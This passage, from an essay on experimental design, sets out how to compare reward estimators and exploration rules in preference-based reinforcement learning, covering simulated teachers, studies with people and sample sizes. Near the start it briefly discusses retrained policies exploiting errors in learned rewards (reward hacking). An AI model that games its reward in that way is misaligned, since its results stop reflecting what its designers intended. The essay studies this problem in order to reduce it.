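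In a small grid world, some policies retrained with a single reward network earned almost nothing, because the network gave high rewards to states that the data rarely covered. Replacing the single network with the average of five removed these failures. Averaging shrinks such errors, as a posterior mean would, but a stronger penalty on a single network might shrink them too. Comparing five networks with one therefore does not show whether averaging helped because it approximates a posterior mean or because it acts like a stronger penalty.

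The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected reward functions and got near-optimal results in three environments. In one of them, a glucose monitoring simulation, performance fell when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. Reporting the retrained policy's return at several training lengths would show when the policy begins to exploit errors in the utility.

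### Stage one: the same comparisons for every estimator

In the first stage, every estimator receives the same comparisons, so any difference must come from the inference. The trajectories should come from a mixture of random, partly trained and expert policies, because trajectories from a run of one estimator might give that estimator an advantage. Each repetition uses a new dataset, and researchers fit every estimator to the dataset's first 10, 20, 40 and 80 comparisons.

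At least three estimators are necessary:

- maximum likelihood, with a stopping rule fixed in advance, because the weights can grow without limit
- a point estimate with a Gaussian penalty, which is the MAP estimate
- the posterior mean, with the same Gaussian prior.

Comparing maximum likelihood with the penalised estimate shows the effect of the prior, and comparing the penalised estimate with the posterior mean shows the effect of averaging. If a study leaves out the penalised estimate, a gain from the prior alone can look like a gain from Bayesian inference. A study can add the linear program and the entropy penalty on predictions to the comparison without changing the design.

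Researchers then train policies on each utility with the same algorithm and random seeds, and report regret, the predictive measures and a reward distance.

### Stage two: crossing estimators with exploration rules

In the second stage, the learner collects its own data. Each of the three estimators runs with each of four exploration rules, which gives 12 combinations:

- no entropy term
- an entropy bonus
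- a relative-entropy bound
- exploration directed by the posterior.

Directed exploration needs a posterior, which the point estimators do not provide. We can still run all 12 combinations by computing the same kind of posterior in every run and using it only for exploration. The robot then optimises the chosen estimate plus Wirth's uncertainty bonus. The learner should pick its questions at random in every combination, since a selection rule would add another difference between them.

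Researchers should freeze each final utility and evaluate a new policy trained on it without an exploration term, rather than the one that explored, because exploration can change the scores even when the data and the estimates are the same. Suppose a robot chooses among the four routes with an entropy bonus at temperature 1. The bonus lowers its expected loss under X from 2 to 1.1, because the robot now takes the best route almost half the time, and raises its expected loss under Y from 0 to 0.4.

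Researchers should also put the utilities on a common scale before each policy update, for example by giving them a standard deviation of 1 on a fixed set of trajectories. Otherwise, the strength of the entropy bonus would vary between estimators. Since rescaling also removes the early randomness that a prior can give a policy, researchers should do a few runs without rescaling.

Finally, researchers can refit all three estimators to the comparisons that each run collected. If maximum likelihood does well on data from the posterior mean's run but badly on data from its own run, the problem is the data collected in its run. Refitting needs no new answers, so it takes little effort compared with the original runs.

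The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The penalised estimate and the posterior mean beat maximum likelihood by the same amount | The prior, not averaging over the posterior |
| The posterior mean has lower regret than the penalised estimate | Averaging over the posterior |
| The posterior predicts answers better but regret is equal | Using the posterior for questions or caution, with a point estimate for the policy |
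| Every estimator does better on data from runs with an entropy bonus | The bonus as a way to collect data |
| The relative-entropy bound beats the bonus only without rescaling | The bound as protection against changes of scale |
| Directed exploration wins with equal numbers of comparisons and steps | Using the posterior's spread to choose behaviour |
| Directed exploration wins only when the response model is correct | Undirected exploration, or some random trials as a safeguard |
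| The linear program or maximum likelihood matches the other estimators | The method that needs the least computing |

### Equal budgets

Every learning curve should have the number of comparisons on its horizontal axis, because the person's time is usually the main constraint. Researchers must also keep the number of environment steps equal across methods, since McKinney and colleagues showed that changing it can change the result even when the number of comparisons stays the same.

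Unequal tuning can easily make one method look better than another when it isn't. Suppose two methods are equally good, and researchers try 20 settings for one and five for the other, with one run per setting. If the settings differ only by chance, the best of 20 will score about 1.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of five about 1.2. Each method should therefore get the same number of trials, on tasks or seeds that do not count towards the final result. Researchers should also run the same search over the prior variance for the penalised estimate as for the posterior mean.

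A fair comparison should test the methods twice, once letting each run until it converges and once giving them all the same computing time. Zhou and Biyik found that several of their baselines failed when computing time was equal.

### Simulated teachers

Simulated answers make hundreds of runs affordable and provide a true utility for measuring regret. The risk is that they fit the learner's assumptions too well. B-Pref therefore includes a program that can make several kinds of error. For each pair of segments, it works as follows:

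1. If neither segment reaches a minimum total reward, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals are close, it reports a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws an answer from the Bradley-Terry model, with more weight on recent steps if the designer wishes.
4. With a small probability, it reverses the answer.

The benchmark uses six teachers, each of which changes at most one setting of an error-free teacher:

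| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | follows Bradley-Terry with β = 1 |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | refuses to compare two poor segments |
| Equal | reports a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

These teachers test different weaknesses. Stoc errs mostly on close calls, as Bradley-Terry assumes, whereas Mistake is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. Myopic is deterministic but puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. Collecting more answers averages out random errors but not this bias.

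A fixed β can produce very different error rates. With β = 1, a teacher errs 48% of the time when two totals differ by 0.1, and less than 0.01% of the time when they differ by 10. Bewley and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the noise until it produces a chosen error rate. A fair comparison should include that rate for every task.

B-Pref tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. By contrast, Bewley and colleagues saw no significant drop until about 20% of the answers were wrong. They collected 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories, so each trajectory appeared in ten comparisons on average. This may have helped errors to cancel, but the different algorithms and tasks could also explain the result.

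PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the environments, but this is not evidence that an entropy bonus helps. PEBBLE's policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, includes an entropy bonus, but it also reuses old experience, and PrefPPO does not. B-Pref gave both algorithms the same pretraining and the same rule for choosing questions, so neither of those explains the difference.

All six teachers judge segments by the rewards received. A fair comparison should also include a teacher that judges by regret, to test whether a method depends on a correct response model.

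### Real people

In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) notes that most benchmarks use simulated users and that researchers know little about how well these match real users. He also considers it unrealistic to expect users to give the 500 or more answers that deep methods currently need.

Akrour's main example of human evidence is the study by Christiano and colleagues, in which training took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. Human answers worked nearly as well as synthetic ones overall, although learning failed in the game Q\*bert. Several contractors shared the work on a task, which he says defeats the purpose of learning one person's preferences.

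Bıyık and colleagues, Knox and colleagues, and Zhou and Biyik ran studies with people to answer other questions. None of these studies compared maximum likelihood, a penalised estimate and a posterior mean on the same person's answers.

Stage one would be easy to run with people, because one set of answers can be used for every estimator. At three to five seconds per answer, 80 comparisons take four to seven minutes. Stage two needs new answers for every combination, so at 60 answers each, the 12 combinations would take one person 36 to 60 minutes, plus time waiting for policies to train. Researchers could therefore run all 12 in simulation and test the most promising three or four with people.

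With real people there is no true utility, so researchers cannot compute regret or a reward distance. They can instead predict each person's held-out answers, and have the same person compare the final behaviours without knowing which method produced them. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a much larger human dataset. They also propose grouping learned rewards by similarity, arguing that larger groups are more likely to be correct. The second proposal has the same weakness as trusting agreement within an ensemble.

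Repeating some questions shows how consistent a person is. If someone gives a different answer on 20% of the repeats, and errors are independent, each answer has about an 11% chance of being wrong, so no estimator can be expected to predict much more than 89% of that person's answers. The statistical analysis should treat people, not answers, as independent, because 80 answers from one person provide little information about how people differ.

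### How many runs

Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by pairing runs. Two methods in a pair start from the same random seed and the same initial trajectories, and in stage one they also receive the same comparisons. The analysis then uses the difference within each pair. Let d be the true average difference, divided by the standard deviation of these differences. The number of pairs needed is approximately

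n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/d)² + 1.96²/2

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 33.3, so 34 pairs are enough.

| Paired runs | Smallest difference detected with 80% power, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.66 |
| 34 | 0.50 |

The Darmstadt study of 2016 used 20 runs on most tasks. Even if its runs had been paired, it would have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation about 44% of the time. Finding no significant difference in a study of that size is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

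Pairing helps less in stage two, because runs that start alike soon collect different data. Interactions are also harder to detect. To find out whether an entropy bonus helps maximum likelihood more than it helps the posterior mean, we have to subtract one difference from another. If the two differences vary independently and by the same amount, detecting an interaction takes about 65 repetitions, compared with 34 for a single difference of the same size.

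The 12 combinations form 66 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about three false positives if no method were better than another. Researchers should choose a few comparisons in advance. With five planned comparisons, each tested at the 1% level, they would need about 50 repetitions to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

A fair comparison should also report how the worst runs perform. B-Pref reports the interquartile mean over ten runs, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters. This limits the influence of outliers, but it can hide failures that occur in one run out of five. In Wirth's grid world, the uncertainty bonus mainly helped the least successful runs, a benefit that an interquartile mean could partly hide.

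### What existing studies supply

No study cited here has run the whole design, but several contain parts of it.

| Study | Same comparisons for every estimator | Penalised or constrained point estimate | Exploration varied separately | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirth and colleagues (2016) | no | no | no | 10 to 20 |
| Wirth's thesis (2017) | one estimator only | no | yes | 30 in most tests |
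| Brown and Niekum (2019) | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| *B-Pref* | no | no | no | 10 |
| Zhou and Biyik | only with random questions | no | no | 12 in the main tests |

Brown and Niekum came closest to stage one by training policies on both the MAP reward and the mean reward from one posterior. Repeating the training with new seeds and training the maximum-likelihood baseline under the same conditions would supply most of what is missing. Wirth's thesis came closest to stage two, but it used only the posterior.

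Computing time probably explains part of the gap. With 34 repetitions, the 12 combinations need 408 runs per task. At up to 30 minutes per iteration, as in Wirth's thesis, and 40 iterations per run, a single task could take more than 8,000 hours. Stage one is the sensible place to begin because it avoids most of this time by not collecting new data between estimates.
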